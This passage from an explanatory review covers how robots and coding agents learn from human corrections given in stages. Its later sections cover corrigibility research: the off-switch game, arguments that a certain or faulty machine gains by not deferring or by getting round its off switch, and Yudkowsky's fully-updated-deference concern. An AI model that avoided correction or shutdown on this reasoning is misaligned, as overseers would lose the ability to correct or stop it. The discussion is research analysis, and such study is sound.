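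Baumann and colleagues also had a language model sort the sessions by how the user behaved. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout and makes one precise correction after another. Users changed their goal partway much less often, in 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of the others. Later corrections therefore usually add to earlier ones rather than reverse them, which favours the unfinished reading. This doesn't show that users had planned the later corrections, because a developer can keep the same goal all day and still notice each fault only on seeing the latest version. The researchers also warn against taking the language model's labels at face value.

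Agents had just presented a finished plan in 14.7% of the cases where users interrupted them, although this step made up only 0.1% of the agents' actions. Some of that difference is expected, since a finished plan is a natural place to stop. It still suggests that people correct more readily when they can see what the agent will do next and nobody has to undo any work.

Users also made many corrections without telling the agent. In the sessions where the researchers could trace who wrote what, people deleted about 30% of the agent's code before saving the work to the project. The researchers checked 100 of these deletions by hand, and in 92 of them the deleted code did not reappear in any form. An agent that learned only from the conversation would have counted all of this code as acceptable.

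The logging tool usually doesn't publish a session if the user gives up and throws the work away, so the sessions missing from the dataset are the ones in which silence was most likely to mean dissatisfaction. The users are also early adopters who work on public projects, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the tool.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, examined 100 of these sessions as groundwork for a benchmark of coding agents. Human annotators read each session and judged that in 56% of them, the first instruction did not cover everything that later proved necessary. Given the sample size, the share across the whole dataset could plausibly be between 46% and 66%.

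For the sessions with incomplete first instructions, the annotators read the later messages, ignored ones such as "continue", and judged whether the agent could have worked out each new requirement before the user stated it. They decided it could have for 52% of the useful messages. They counted any information that had come up before the user's message, including test results and errors from the agent's own work, so the agent could not necessarily have worked out these requirements at the start. They also knew how each session had turned out, which probably made some requirements look more obvious than they had been.

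An agent could therefore start by assuming that a first instruction in this kind of work is slightly more likely to be incomplete than complete. That is close to the even odds in the cup calculation, but "incomplete" covers more here. It includes requirements the user had in mind but left for later, ones they forgot to mention, and ones they discovered only when something broke. Asking "anything else?" after the first instruction would reveal the requirements the user already had in mind and perhaps some of the forgotten ones.

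Conversations with chatbots show a similar pattern. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections. In ordinary conversations from the WildChat collection, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback on the chatbot's answer. In LMSYS, where people mostly came to compare chatbots, 43 of 74 did. From the fifth message on, nearly all messages in both collections contained feedback. Most of the feedback was negative. People rephrased their request, pointed out an error or asked for something that was missing.

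The LMSYS figures are probably too high for typical use, because the conversations came from an earlier study that selected them for containing feedback. Long conversations are also a biased sample. People who get a good answer tend to leave, so those still writing at the fifth message disproportionately have something left to fix. Positive feedback was rare, so a chatbot cannot wait for praise as a sign that the user has finished.

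When praise did occur, it sometimes had little to do with quality. Some LMSYS users praised a chatbot for going along with a request it should have refused, to encourage it to go further. They used praise to steer the next step, much as the dog trainers did.

### Whether the person meant to go on

In these studies, the researchers never asked people, as they gave feedback, whether they had more to give. The participants in Hilpert and colleagues' study described plans but could not carry them out. The annotators of the coding sessions could see that a requirement came late, but not whether the user had been holding it back. In the grocery bag study, people knew the whole objective and could correct only one arm at a time, so they must often have expected to make more corrections, but the researchers did not measure this.

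For some purposes, the person's intention may not matter. How long a robot should wait depends on how likely another correction is and how soon it would come, not on whether the person planned to straighten the cup all along or noticed the tilt only after lowering it. Researchers could estimate both the likelihood and the delay from data they already have. In both analyses of the shape-placing task, people were free to correct the arm again after it resumed moving, but the researchers examined only the first correction in each attempt. Measuring how often a second correction followed, and how many seconds later, would replace two of the invented numbers in the cup calculation.

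The intention does matter when a robot is deciding whether to ask a question, because questions help most when the person already has an answer. But intention is hard to infer from records of behaviour, since someone who planned to fix the tilt and someone who noticed it late both push the cup down and then straighten it. Sporring (2026), in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, makes the same point about people who correct a computer's outlines of objects in images. A model may accurately predict where someone will click next without identifying what they intend.

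Some image-labelling programs avoid the question by making people show when they have finished. Sporring contrasts two labelling programs. In Cellpose 2.0, a person corrects and completes all the outlines in an image before the program retrains, so it can treat whatever they left unchanged as correct. In RootPainter, people mark only a few places, and the program treats the rest of the image as unknown. A robot arm could have a button for people to press when they have finished giving feedback, although they would have to remember to press it.

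Measuring the intention directly would require a different kind of experiment. Researchers could stop people after a correction and ask whether they had finished, but the question would prompt some of them to look for faults they had not noticed. A better design would have people watch the whole motion, write down everything they dislike, and then correct the arm. Comparing the list with the order of their pushes would show which faults they left for later and which they never corrected. Writing a list might also make people more systematic than usual, so a second group would have to do the task without one.

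## Limiting what is learned from one correction

A person who pushes the cup down may also tilt it a little further. It is hard to move an arm with seven joints in exactly one direction, and the robot cannot tell which part of the movement the person meant. If it also learns from the extra tilt, the person has to use later corrections to undo what it learned. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. It is especially likely when someone corrects in stages, because each correction may disturb something that was already right or that the person had not yet reached.

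### The online rule and the one-feature rule

The robot in Losey and colleagues' studies revises its weights while the person is still pushing:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of corrected trajectory − features of original trajectory)

This online rule is the coactive update with a learning rate, α, that sets the size of each step. The researchers derive it by choosing the weights that maximize how far the corrected trajectory's score exceeds the original's, minus a penalty for moving away from the old weights. The person's effort doesn't affect this choice because it doesn't depend on the weights.

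Suppose α is 0.1 and both weights start at zero. The push lowers the cup's height from 4 to 1 but increases its tilt from 3 to 4:

height weight = 0 + 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3

tilt weight = 0 + 0.1 × (+1) = +0.1

The robot now treats tilt as something the person likes. The correction may still have been an improvement overall, but the robot mistakenly gave both changes credit for it.

The one-feature rule assumes that the person means to change only one feature at any moment. Ideally, the robot would work out how changing each weight would alter its best trajectory, and pick the weight whose effect most resembles the push. That takes too long during a movement, so Losey and colleagues instead have the robot update only the weight of the feature that changed most. In the example, the height weight becomes −0.3 and the tilt weight stays at zero. The features need comparable scales for this to work.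 With height in metres and tilt in degrees, almost every push would look like a correction of the tilt.

The rule chooses again at every time step, so the person can correct the tilt a moment later. In one test, a simulated person who wanted the cup lower also tended to pull it towards their own body by mistake. They had to correct the robot at an average of 5.24 time steps under the online rule and 3.56 under the one-feature rule. When the simulated person made no such errors, the two rules gave the same result.

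### Twelve people and two rules

The ten-person study of learning from pushes could not distinguish between the two rules, because each of its tasks left only one weight to learn. In a second study, Losey and colleagues gave twelve participants two tasks. In one, the arm carried a cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle, much like the arm with the coffee.

Everyone used both rules on both tasks. The experimenters showed them the original and the desired motion and explained how each rule learned, but did not tell them to correct one fault at a time. The table gives the effect of the one-feature rule compared with the online rule:

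| Measure | Only height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between learned and true weights | No significant difference | Better |
| Cup angle in the learned motion | Better | Better |
| Height in the learned motion | Worse | Better |
| Weight updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |
| Force and time spent correcting | No significant difference | No significant difference |

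The one-feature rule clearly helped when there were two faults. With one fault, it protected the angle, which was already right, but the robot learned the height less accurately, which the researchers had not expected. This may be because some pushes disturbed the angle more than the height, so the rule discarded the height correction the person had intended.

The rules also did not differ significantly overall in how far the arm's actual motion fell short of the ideal. The benefit was in what the robot had learned by the end, which matters much more if it will carry a cup again. Participants felt that the one-feature robot updated the right things and needed less undoing, but they did not feel more successful as teachers or find the remaining mistakes easier to undo. They also knew which rule the robot was using, so the explanation of the rule may have influenced their ratings.

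### Side effects the person accepts

The one-feature rule works less well when someone lowers and straightens the cup in one movement than when they do one after the other. If a single push reduces the height by 3 and the tilt by 2, the robot learns only about height, goes back to tilting the cup, and needs another correction.

It can also go wrong when a person accepts a side effect that they plan to reverse later, as with the bag of groceries. The invented numbers below show how much each of two pushes changes the bag's progress and squeeze. The weights start at zero, α is 1, and the robot does not replan between pushes.

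| | First push (progress, squeeze) | Second push (progress, squeeze) | Final weights, online rule | Final weights, one-feature rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light squeeze | +1, +0.6 | 0, −0.6 | 1, 0 | 1, −0.6 |
| Heavy squeeze | +0.3, +0.5 | +0.7, −0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.7, +0.5 |

When the squeeze is light, the one-feature rule does better than the online rule. It ignores the squeeze as it happens, then learns from the repair that the person dislikes squeezing. When the squeeze is heavy, the rule wrongly treats this side effect as the purpose of the first push. It then ignores the repair because progress changed more. The robot ends up with a learned preference for squeezing the groceries, even though the person has finished and left the bag in good shape.

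The second push cancels the mistake under the online rule, as it does under the coactive update. The one-feature rule is therefore safe only when side effects are usually smaller than the changes people intend. The sequence likelihood avoids this problem because it is computed from the pushes together.

### Corrections the robot cannot explain

Both rules assume that the person is correcting something the robot has a feature for. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes the robot's arm away from their body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but the push happens to bring the arm closer to the table, so the robot learns to travel lower. The one-feature rule cannot prevent this if height is the only feature that changed. A belief over many sets of weights doesn't prevent it either, because none of the sets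 includes a weight for distance from people.

The safeguard in Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, rests on the idea that people don't waste effort. The robot calculates the gentlest push that would have changed its features by the same amount. If the person pushed much harder than that, they were probably trying to do something else. The comparison gives an estimate of β, the person's consistency in the noisily rational model:

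β = k ÷ [2λ × (force² − smallest sufficient force²)]

Here k is the number of independent directions in which the person can push, and λ (lambda) sets how much they mind effort. Suppose k = 2, λ = 1, and only the downward part of a push affects height. Someone who pushes down with a force of 3 and sideways with 0.5 uses a squared force of 9.25 when 9 would have been enough, so β is 4. Someone who pushes down with 3 and sideways with 4 uses a squared force of 25, so β is only about 0.06. Both pushes lower the cup equally, but in the second case the lower height looks like a by-product.

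From β, the robot estimates p, the probability that the correction concerns a feature it knows, and scales the update accordingly:

new weights = old weights + α × p × (change in features)

At p = 1 this is the online rule, and at p = 0 the robot learns nothing. In the earlier example, a p of 0.1 would move the height weight by −0.03 instead of −0.3. In the full method, p also depends on how well the new weights account for the change, so the robot has to solve for p and the weights together. People often disturb several features at once, so the researchers estimate β for each feature separately.

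To link β to p, the researchers needed pushes whose purpose they knew. Twelve people each used one push per run to correct a robot arm's height, its distance from them or the angle of its cup. The researchers analysed the recordings as though the robot's model included only some of these features. The estimated β was significantly higher when the model included the feature the person was correcting. Pushes aimed at missing features still noticeably changed the included ones, so a robot using the online rule would have learned from those pushes.

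The user study also had twelve participants, who corrected a cup's height or its angle. In the half of the tasks where the robot lacked the feature they were correcting, the safeguard brought the motion closer to the one they wanted and reduced how far the weights moved. In the other tasks it made no significant difference. Bobu and colleagues take this to mean that the safeguard does no harm when the robot's features are adequate, but twelve people are too few to rule out modest harm.

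Participants noticed less unintended learning, but they did not think the robot understood them better or did the task more the way they wanted. This is to be expected, because a robot that ignores a push about an unknown feature still hasn't learned what the person wanted.

The method can also assign high confidence to a wrong explanation. In a related test, people gave complete demonstrations in which they kept a cup away from their own body, which the robot again had no feature for. From one starting position, some of their paths also stayed away from a laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they were protecting the laptop. Adding features makes such coincidences more likely, because one of the features will nearly always fit the demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave.

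This second weakness is a problem for partial corrections. Suppose there is a vase under the arm, and the person moves the arm sideways with a force of 4 and down with a force of 1, meaning to lower it properly once it is past the vase. The squared force is 17 when 1 would have been enough, so β is again about 0.06, and the robot discards a valid first step. The robot can also accept a first step that does temporary harm. If someone squeezes the grocery bag with one direct push, they change its features with little wasted effort, so the robot learns from the squeeze with high confidence. The estimate depends on how much effort the changes took, not on whether the person wants them to last.

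A robot may be able to use a correction it discarded once it has more input. When people demonstrated keeping the cup close to the table, they lowered it gradually, whereas the ideal path under the robot's feature dropped to table height at once. The feature therefore seemed to explain a single demonstration poorly, but the robot learned the right objective from all twelve together. A robot that kept the pushes it could not explain, and reconsidered them after the next push, might learn from the first step of a correction in the same way.

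### Being unsure about some weights and not others

A learning rate treats every weight alike, whether the robot has learned it from one push or from a hundred. The Kalman filter in Losey and O'Malley's method replaces it with a gain that depends on how uncertain each weight is. If each feature responds only to its own weight, one unit for one unit, the rule for each weight is:

gain = variance ÷ (variance + noise)

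new weight = old weight + gain × change in feature

new variance = (1 − gain) × variance

The variance measures the robot's uncertainty about the weight, and the noise measures how imprecisely people correct. Suppose the noise is 1, the height variance is 1, and the tilt variance is only 0.01 because the robot learned about tilt on earlier deliveries. A push that changes the height by −3 and the tilt by +1 moves the height weight by −1.5 and the tilt weight by only 0.01. Because the robot is already fairly certain of the tilt weight, an accidental change in tilt hardly affects that weight.

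However, the new variance doesn't depend on what the person did. The filter models every correction as a noisy attempt at the best possible trajectory, so a push that leaves the tilt unchanged counts as evidence for the current tilt weight. If both variances start at 1, five pushes that change only the height shrink the tilt variance to one sixth. The robot becomes much more certain about tilt, though the person may not have got to it yet. In this form, the filter treats each correction as complete. Losey and O'Malley let the weights drift between corrections, which adds back some uncertainty, but they do this because people may change their preferences. A designer who expects partial corrections could reduce the variance only for features the push changed, though the robot would then never learn from what the person left unchanged.

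How the robot uses its uncertainty also matters. In Losey and O'Malley's example, a person pushes an arm away from a laptop that stands near a table. A robot with a single estimate concludes that it should avoid both, while one that tracks uncertainty is sure about the laptop but unsure about the table. Once the corrections stop, the second robot can plan for the worst of several plausible objectives, each with one source of uncertainty shifted up or down by a standard deviation. It then avoids the table too, but as a precaution that a later correction can easily overturn. If it were unsure whether the person liked or disliked tilting the cup, the same planning would keep the cup upright.

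Losey and O'Malley tested the filter only on simulated people, whose corrections were partial in the sense that each moved only one point of the path, the one furthest from where the person wanted it. The filter still learned faster than a rule that kept only a single estimate. The advantage may be small in simple tasks. When Losey and colleagues simulated a person with one unknown weight, a robot with a full belief had a regret of 0.55, compared with 0.62 for a robot with a single estimate. With only one weight to learn, though, there was no second feature to mislead the robot.

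### Training the learning rule

Designers can also build the update rule around the mistakes they expect. *StROL* (Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2023) starts from the condition that an update should bring the robot's weights closer to the true ones. If the true weight is −1 and the estimate is 0, any step between 0 and −2 helps, but a step of −2.5 leaves the estimate further from the true weight than before. Someone who pushes too hard can therefore make a robot arm alternate between avoiding an object and approaching it.

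Before anyone uses the robot, the designer specifies which objectives are likely and how imprecisely people push. A neural network then trains on simulated pushes and learns a term to add to the online rule, so that more pushes move the weights towards the simulated person's objective. The researchers kept this term no larger than the original update, because without a limit it could make some unexpected objectives impossible to teach.

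Mehta and colleagues compared StROL with the one-feature rule and the confidence method. They argue that the one-feature rule learns slowly because it changes one weight at a time, and that the confidence method may learn nothing from a very imprecise person. Twelve people taught a real robot arm three ways of carrying a cup past a plate and a pitcher. With StROL, they spent less time correcting the arm, its motion was closer to what they had tried to teach, and they found teaching more intuitive. With the older methods, some participants corrected the arm for a long time without success, and others gave up after a few pushes.

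StROL had an advantage over the other methods because two of the three tasks were among the likely objectives in its training. The main results also combine all three tasks. In simulations with a robot arm, StROL did better than the older methods when people were much less precise than in training, but only about as well as they did when the assumed objectives were wrong.

For partial corrections, those assumed objectives can fill in preferences the person hasn't yet shown. If everyone in the training simulations who wants a low cup also wants it upright, a push down can change the tilt weight even though the push didn't change the tilt. None of the other safeguards would do this. The change would probably be right for a full cup of coffee, but someone who likes an empty cup tilted would have to correct a preference they never expressed.

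### Adding words and moving objects

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have mostly tried to make the correction itself less ambiguous. In *QuickLAP* (2025), people can speak while they push. The paper reports that in one robot-arm test, the error in the learned weights was about 0.10 with pushes alone, 0.044 with pushes and words, and 0.043 with words alone. In the words-alone case, however, the language model that interpreted the words also had a detailed description of the push. The test therefore supports telling the robot what a push was for, but it doesn't show that the robot could learn as well without information about the push.

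*Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to work out from an instruction which details of a scene are irrelevant, and trains the robot to ignore them. It did up to 15% better than earlier methods that combined language with demonstrations, and needed up to 4.7 times less data. It learns from demonstrations, not corrections, but the same masking could stop an accidental tilt from affecting an update. However, a partial correction such as "keep it low" does not mention tilt, and a model that assumed everything unmentioned was irrelevant would be treating the correction as complete.

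*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) criticises methods that treat inconsistent behaviour across demonstrations as a sign that a feature doesn't matter, because the person may not have shown how to handle it. Its robot identifies such features and requests demonstrations that address them. In a study with a physical robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations when the robot explained which feature it was unsure about than when they had no guidance or only watched it move.

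The person can also correct the robot by changing its surroundings instead of its motion. Dragging an arm away from a laptop may also move it away from a cup beside the laptop, lengthen its path and change its posture. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, the robot repeats the same motion while the person moves objects until the motion is acceptable. Since the motion doesn't change, its speed and posture can't explain why it became acceptable.

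The paper tests this in a scene where the robot should avoid a laptop but does not need to avoid a nearby cup. When given corrections to the robot's motion, all of the models learned to avoid the area around both objects, not just the laptop. When given edits that moved the laptop, a model with hand-designed measures of where the arm was relative to each object came close to the right answer. Two models that had to learn these relations themselves kept the arm away from too wide an area, and an earlier method could not link the preference to the laptop at all.

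The researchers produced all the corrections and edits themselves, so it is not yet known how other people would use the method. Someone might move a laptop because they need it rather than because the arm came too close. Edits also cannot express preferences about the motion itself, such as the tilt of a cup in the robot's grip, and they can be incomplete. If a person has moved the laptop but not yet reached for a vase, the robot remains as unsure about the vase as it was about the tilt.

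## Acting, waiting or asking before the feedback is complete

In the cup example, just after the push, the robot estimated a 22% chance that tilt matters. After 2.5 seconds of silence from a person who was still there, its estimate was 6.5%. How the robot should act on either estimate depends on how serious a mistake would be.

Suppose that carrying on with a tilt the person minds costs 10 units, in spilled coffee and mopping up. Asking "Is the angle all right?" costs 1, because it interrupts them. Assume for now that they answer correctly. If p is the chance that a fault remains:

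expected cost of acting = 10 × p

cost of asking = 1

The robot should ask when p is above 10%. It asks at 22%, where acting has an expected loss of 2.2, and carries on at 6.5%, where the expected loss is 0.65.

The robot could also wait before deciding. With the earlier numbers, there is a 16% chance that the person straightens the cup within five intervals, which gives the robot its answer without asking. Otherwise it acts on the 6.5% estimate. With this plan, the average loss from mistakes is 0.55, so waiting is better than asking straight away if the delay adds a loss of less than 0.45. If the person's second push also counts as a loss of 1, the delay must add less than 0.29. Four silent intervals would be enough to bring the estimate below 10%.

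A question helps only if the answer can prevent the mistake, so the full rule is:

ask if p > cost of asking ÷ (cost of a mistake × chance that the answer prevents it)

If half of the people who mind the tilt would say "it's fine" without looking, the threshold for asking rises to 20%, so a 22% chance that the person minds barely justifies asking. If the person has left the room, asking is pointless however likely they are to mind.

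*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to assistants that converse. In its model, the user can correct the assistant after it acts or end the conversation, so the assistant can sometimes learn what the user wants by acting as well as by asking. The paper also tests its assistant on simulated users who differ from the assistant's internal model of them. This is a sensible precaution, because even a well-chosen threshold can lead to the wrong decision if the robot compares it with an inaccurate probability.

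### Mistakes that cannot be undone

If the cup is empty, a wrong angle only means the person has to push again, a loss of, say, 2 units. The threshold is then 50%, and the robot should carry on and let the person correct it. If the cup is full and passes over a laptop, a mistake might mean a loss of 100 units, and the threshold falls to 1%. Silence alone can never lower the estimate below 2.7%, so the robot should ask, however long it has waited. The same is true for any mistake more than about 37 times as bad as asking.

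Sometimes a cautious action is better than either. The robot could straighten the cup without asking. There is a 78% chance that the person didn't mind the tilt, in which case straightening the cup might cause 0.5 units of annoyance, so the average annoyance is only 0.39 units. But this works only if one action is nearly harmless whatever the person wants.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) builds a writing and coding assistant on a related idea. The assistant doesn't try to infer the person's goal. It completes only highly predictable text, such as routine code, and leaves the design decisions to the person. The equivalent for the cup is to lower it immediately, since the intended height is the same whether or not the feedback is finished, and to delay only what depends on the tilt.

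If the robot acts between two corrections, it can also make the second one misleading. Suppose the cup leans 20 degrees and the person is reaching out to straighten it. The robot guesses what they want and turns the cup 15 degrees towards upright just as their hand arrives. The person still turns it the 20 degrees they had planned, so it ends up leaning 15 degrees the other way. A robot that learned from this push would conclude that the person wanted more tilt, because their hand increased it from 5 degrees to 15. While someone's hand is on or near the arm, the robot should probably avoid changing anything they haven't just corrected.

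A helper can also wait too long. In a test in *MindZero* (2026), a helper watches a simulated person assemble two coloured blocks and must work out which colours they want. Its score is how much faster the person finishes with its help. If it waits until it is sure, there is little left for it to do, but committing to the wrong colour and switching later can lower its score a great deal.

### A reward function as a first draft

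Engineers correct robots in stages too. They write a reward function, watch what the robot does, find a fault and revise the function. Between revisions, the robot usually treats the current version as exactly what the engineers want. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argued that the robot should treat the function as evidence of what they want, and take into account where they tested it.

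In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. None of her practice maps contains lava, and she forgets that lava exists. A robot that takes her function literally may later drive straight through some. To avoid this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write functions that work well on their practice maps:

P(written function given true objective) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the behaviour it produces on the practice maps)

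Suppose the robot starts with a 50% belief that Alice minds lava, and β is 1. If the practice maps contain no lava, her function works equally well whether or not she minds it, so the belief stays at 50%. Suppose instead that one practice map did contain lava, and she chose a function that took the robot across it rather than one that took it around. If crossing is 3 units worse than going around for a designer who minds lava and 1 unit better for one who doesn't, the first would make this choice 5% of the time and the second 73%. The robot's belief that she minds lava then falls to 6%. As with the cup, an omission counts as evidence only if the person had a chance to notice the problem.

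The robot in the study planned for the worst case among the objectives that fitted the evidence. On simulated maps where lava covered 5% of the ground, it entered lava far less often than a robot that took the designer's function literally. It also learned to avoid lava when it had no lava detector and only 50 noisy measurements of the terrain. The robot did worse when the designer's function relied on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target.

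Worst-case planning needs a reference point, and the choice determines what the robot does when it is very uncertain. If the starting position always counts as zero, the robot tries to stay where it is. If average behaviour from the practice maps counts as zero, the robot does something close to what the designer has already seen. This second choice worked best in a preliminary comparison. With either choice, the robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to solving this problem.

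He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, worked out how a robot could choose those questions. They kept the same model of the designer and added up the rewards over all the environments considered so far:

P(written function given true objective) ∝ exp(β × sum over environments of the true reward of the behaviour it produces there)

Their robot also takes account of revisions that the designer has not made yet. It shows the designer a new environment, the designer revises the function to work there, and the robot updates its belief. To choose the environment, it estimates how much it would learn from the revision:

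value of an environment = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after the revision

They measure uncertainty as entropy. If the chance that tilt matters is 22%, the entropy is 0.76 bits. Showing the designer an arm carrying an empty cup would leave it at 0.76, because no designer would revise the function after seeing that, whatever they thought about spills. Showing an arm carrying a full cup at an angle could reduce the entropy to zero.

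Ideally, the robot would choose the environments that most improve its later performance. He and Dragan use information as a substitute because the robot doesn't know in advance where it will work, and they look only one revision ahead to keep the computation manageable. But the most informative environment may not be the most useful one, because a 22% doubt amounts to 0.76 bits whether a mistake would ruin a laptop or just look untidy.

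Their update also treats each revision as independent evidence. When a designer keeps revising one function to suit every environment so far, the update counts the first environment again with each revision, so the robot may become overconfident.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane past two other cars and two traffic cones. The designer set the weights of six features, including speed, control effort and distance from other cars. The researchers compared three ways of choosing the next road to show: the most informative, the most crowded, and a random one. With simulated designers, the informative roads led to significantly lower regret on new roads. This advantage did not depend on knowing exactly how careful the designers were, since their β was at least ten times lower than the method assumed. Some of the most useful roads looked easy,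 including a nearly empty one where the current reward function made the car crash.

Fourteen robotics experts then designed reward functions over four rounds. The functions they wrote using informative roads led to the fewest violations, such as collisions or driving off the road. Their ratings also suggested that these roads exposed more of the remaining faults than crowded roads did. This evidence is weaker than that from the simulations, because the experts all came from the researchers' own institution and produced only 36 designs.

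Language models can now do much of this revising. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six systems in which a model writes a reward function, trains a simulated robot with it, and revises it after seeing the results. Extra rounds brought diminishing returns, probably because most revisions only adjusted the weights of existing features. Only four of the 30 design choices the researchers tested clearly helped, including showing the model its last four turns of revisions.

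Some of the resulting robots scored well but behaved in ways people would not want. Nine walking and crawling policies earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, yet two human raters, a very small sample, judged all nine unnatural. A simulated care robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. A long history of revisions is therefore weak evidence that a reward function is complete, because every revision may have adjusted the same few features.

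### Certainty and the off switch

A robot that no longer expects corrections also has less reason to accept them. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed a robot that can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or announce the action and let a person decide whether to switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but only the person knows the action's value, U. Both receive U if the action goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't.

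A perfectly rational person allows the action only if U is positive. The robot's gain from deferring, compared with its next best option, is the smaller of two amounts:

P(U > 0) × average U when positive

P(U < 0) × average loss when U is negative

The gain is positive as long as the robot considers both signs possible, and zero once it is certain of the sign.

Suppose finishing the cup delivery is worth 4 if the tilt is fine and −6 if it isn't. The table compares acting immediately with deferring to a perfect judge or a fallible one. The fallible judge follows the noisily rational formula with β = 0.5, so they stop a good delivery 12% of the time and allow a bad one 5% of the time.

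| Chance that tilt matters | Act immediately | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to a fallible person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 1.80 | 3.12 | 2.69 |
| 6.5% | 3.35 | 3.74 | 3.28 |
| 0% | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.52 |

At 22%, the robot should defer to either person. Below about 8%, it expects to do better by not giving the fallible person a chance to stop it, though at 6.5% the gain is slight. A robot that is certain gains nothing by deferring to a perfect judge and expects to do worse by deferring to a fallible one.

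If the robot decides too early that the person has finished, it can misread later corrections as well as spill the cup. If it is certain that only height matters and the person then reaches out to straighten the cup, it has to treat this second correction as the person's mistake.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, not when it was as uncertain as possible. Excessive doubt did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from. The researchers also point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the person's preferences as messages that the robot learns from, and reaches a compatible result. If the person is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

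*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) argues that the case for deference assumes that the game happens once, that the person is rational, and that asking for their feedback carries no penalty. Small changes to these assumptions can remove the case for deference. In the table, deferring to a perfect judge at 6.5% gains only 0.39, so a penalty of 1 for the interruption is enough to make the robot go ahead. Corrections in stages break the single-game assumption, because someone who allows the delivery to continue may still intend to straighten the cup before it arrives.

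Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop a further assumption, that the person knows everything the machine knows. In their example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. It can tell whether the code suits an old or a new operating system, but only the person knows which system they have. The assistant can only ask whether to run the code. The payoffs are:

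| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New system | −1 (nothing happens) | 5 |

All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, the person does best by agreeing only when they have the new system, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The best policy for both sides therefore includes acting without permission, even though the person is perfectly rational.

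A person who cannot see the cup's tilt is in a similar position. Telling them about the tilt can never lower the payoff that person and assistant could achieve together, but Garber and colleagues prove that giving a person more information sometimes makes the best assistant defer to that person less.

### When the machine's model is wrong

In all these games, the machine considers the right possibilities. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) objects that a machine with a programming error may not. In its example, a machine chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. A person knows the risky option's value and can advise the machine. But in one machine out of ten, a reversed sign makes the machine treat 2 and 54 as the possible values of the risky option.

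The faulty machine is uncertain, but it prefers the risky option either way, so no advice can change its choice. In 5% of all cases it loses 50, which is more than the person could gain in all the others. An off switch doesn't help if the machine decides for itself whether to obey it. If the machine has to obey, the person can advise the safe option and switch off any machine that ignores the advice, which gives an average payoff of 0.9. Even then, a faulty machine may find a way around the switch.

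The same thing can happen without a programming error if the robot has no feature for what the person is correcting. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is wrong. For a robot arm, that means a stop button that does not depend on what the robot has inferred. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a learner of this kind shuts down properly under certain conditions. These include two that are not easy to guarantee in a kitchen: the learner knows what the person has observed, and the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown.

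Another objection, the problem of fully updated deference, comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it and prints an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch game paper. An uncertain machine accepts correction because the person has information it lacks. But it could keep observing people until it has learned all it can, and then act without deferring. If it can predict this, it has a reason to avoid being switched off before then. If its way of learning from people was wrong, it will end up pursuing the wrong objective and resisting anyone who tries to change that objective.

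Russell replied that a machine could become certain of a very bad objective only if its starting beliefs had ruled out the right one. If the final objective were slightly wrong, so that people got 99.9% of the possible benefit, they would probably still be far better off than without the machine. Yudkowsky answered that the machine doesn't have to be certain to stop looking for evidence. It stops when gathering more is no longer worthwhile, and its best guess at that point may be far from what people want. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two disagree mainly about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

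The cup calculation includes a version of Yudkowsky's stopping point. After five silent intervals, the robot judges that a question is no longer worth 1 unit, and it acts. If its model of the person is right, they would want it to act, since nobody wants to answer questions for ever. But the robot reached its 6.5% estimate by assuming that someone who still means to fix the tilt has a 0.3 chance of doing so in each half-second. If people correct late and the chance is really 0.05, the right estimate is 18%, and the robot should have asked. It cannot discover this error from the silence, because the silence is consistent with its model.

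Russell's reply suggests giving the robot starting beliefs that allow for people who are slow to correct it. Designers can do this for a robot that carries coffee because they can measure how long people take. But they have no list of everything people might care about, so the objection is much more serious for more capable machines.

### Assistants that help without knowing the goal

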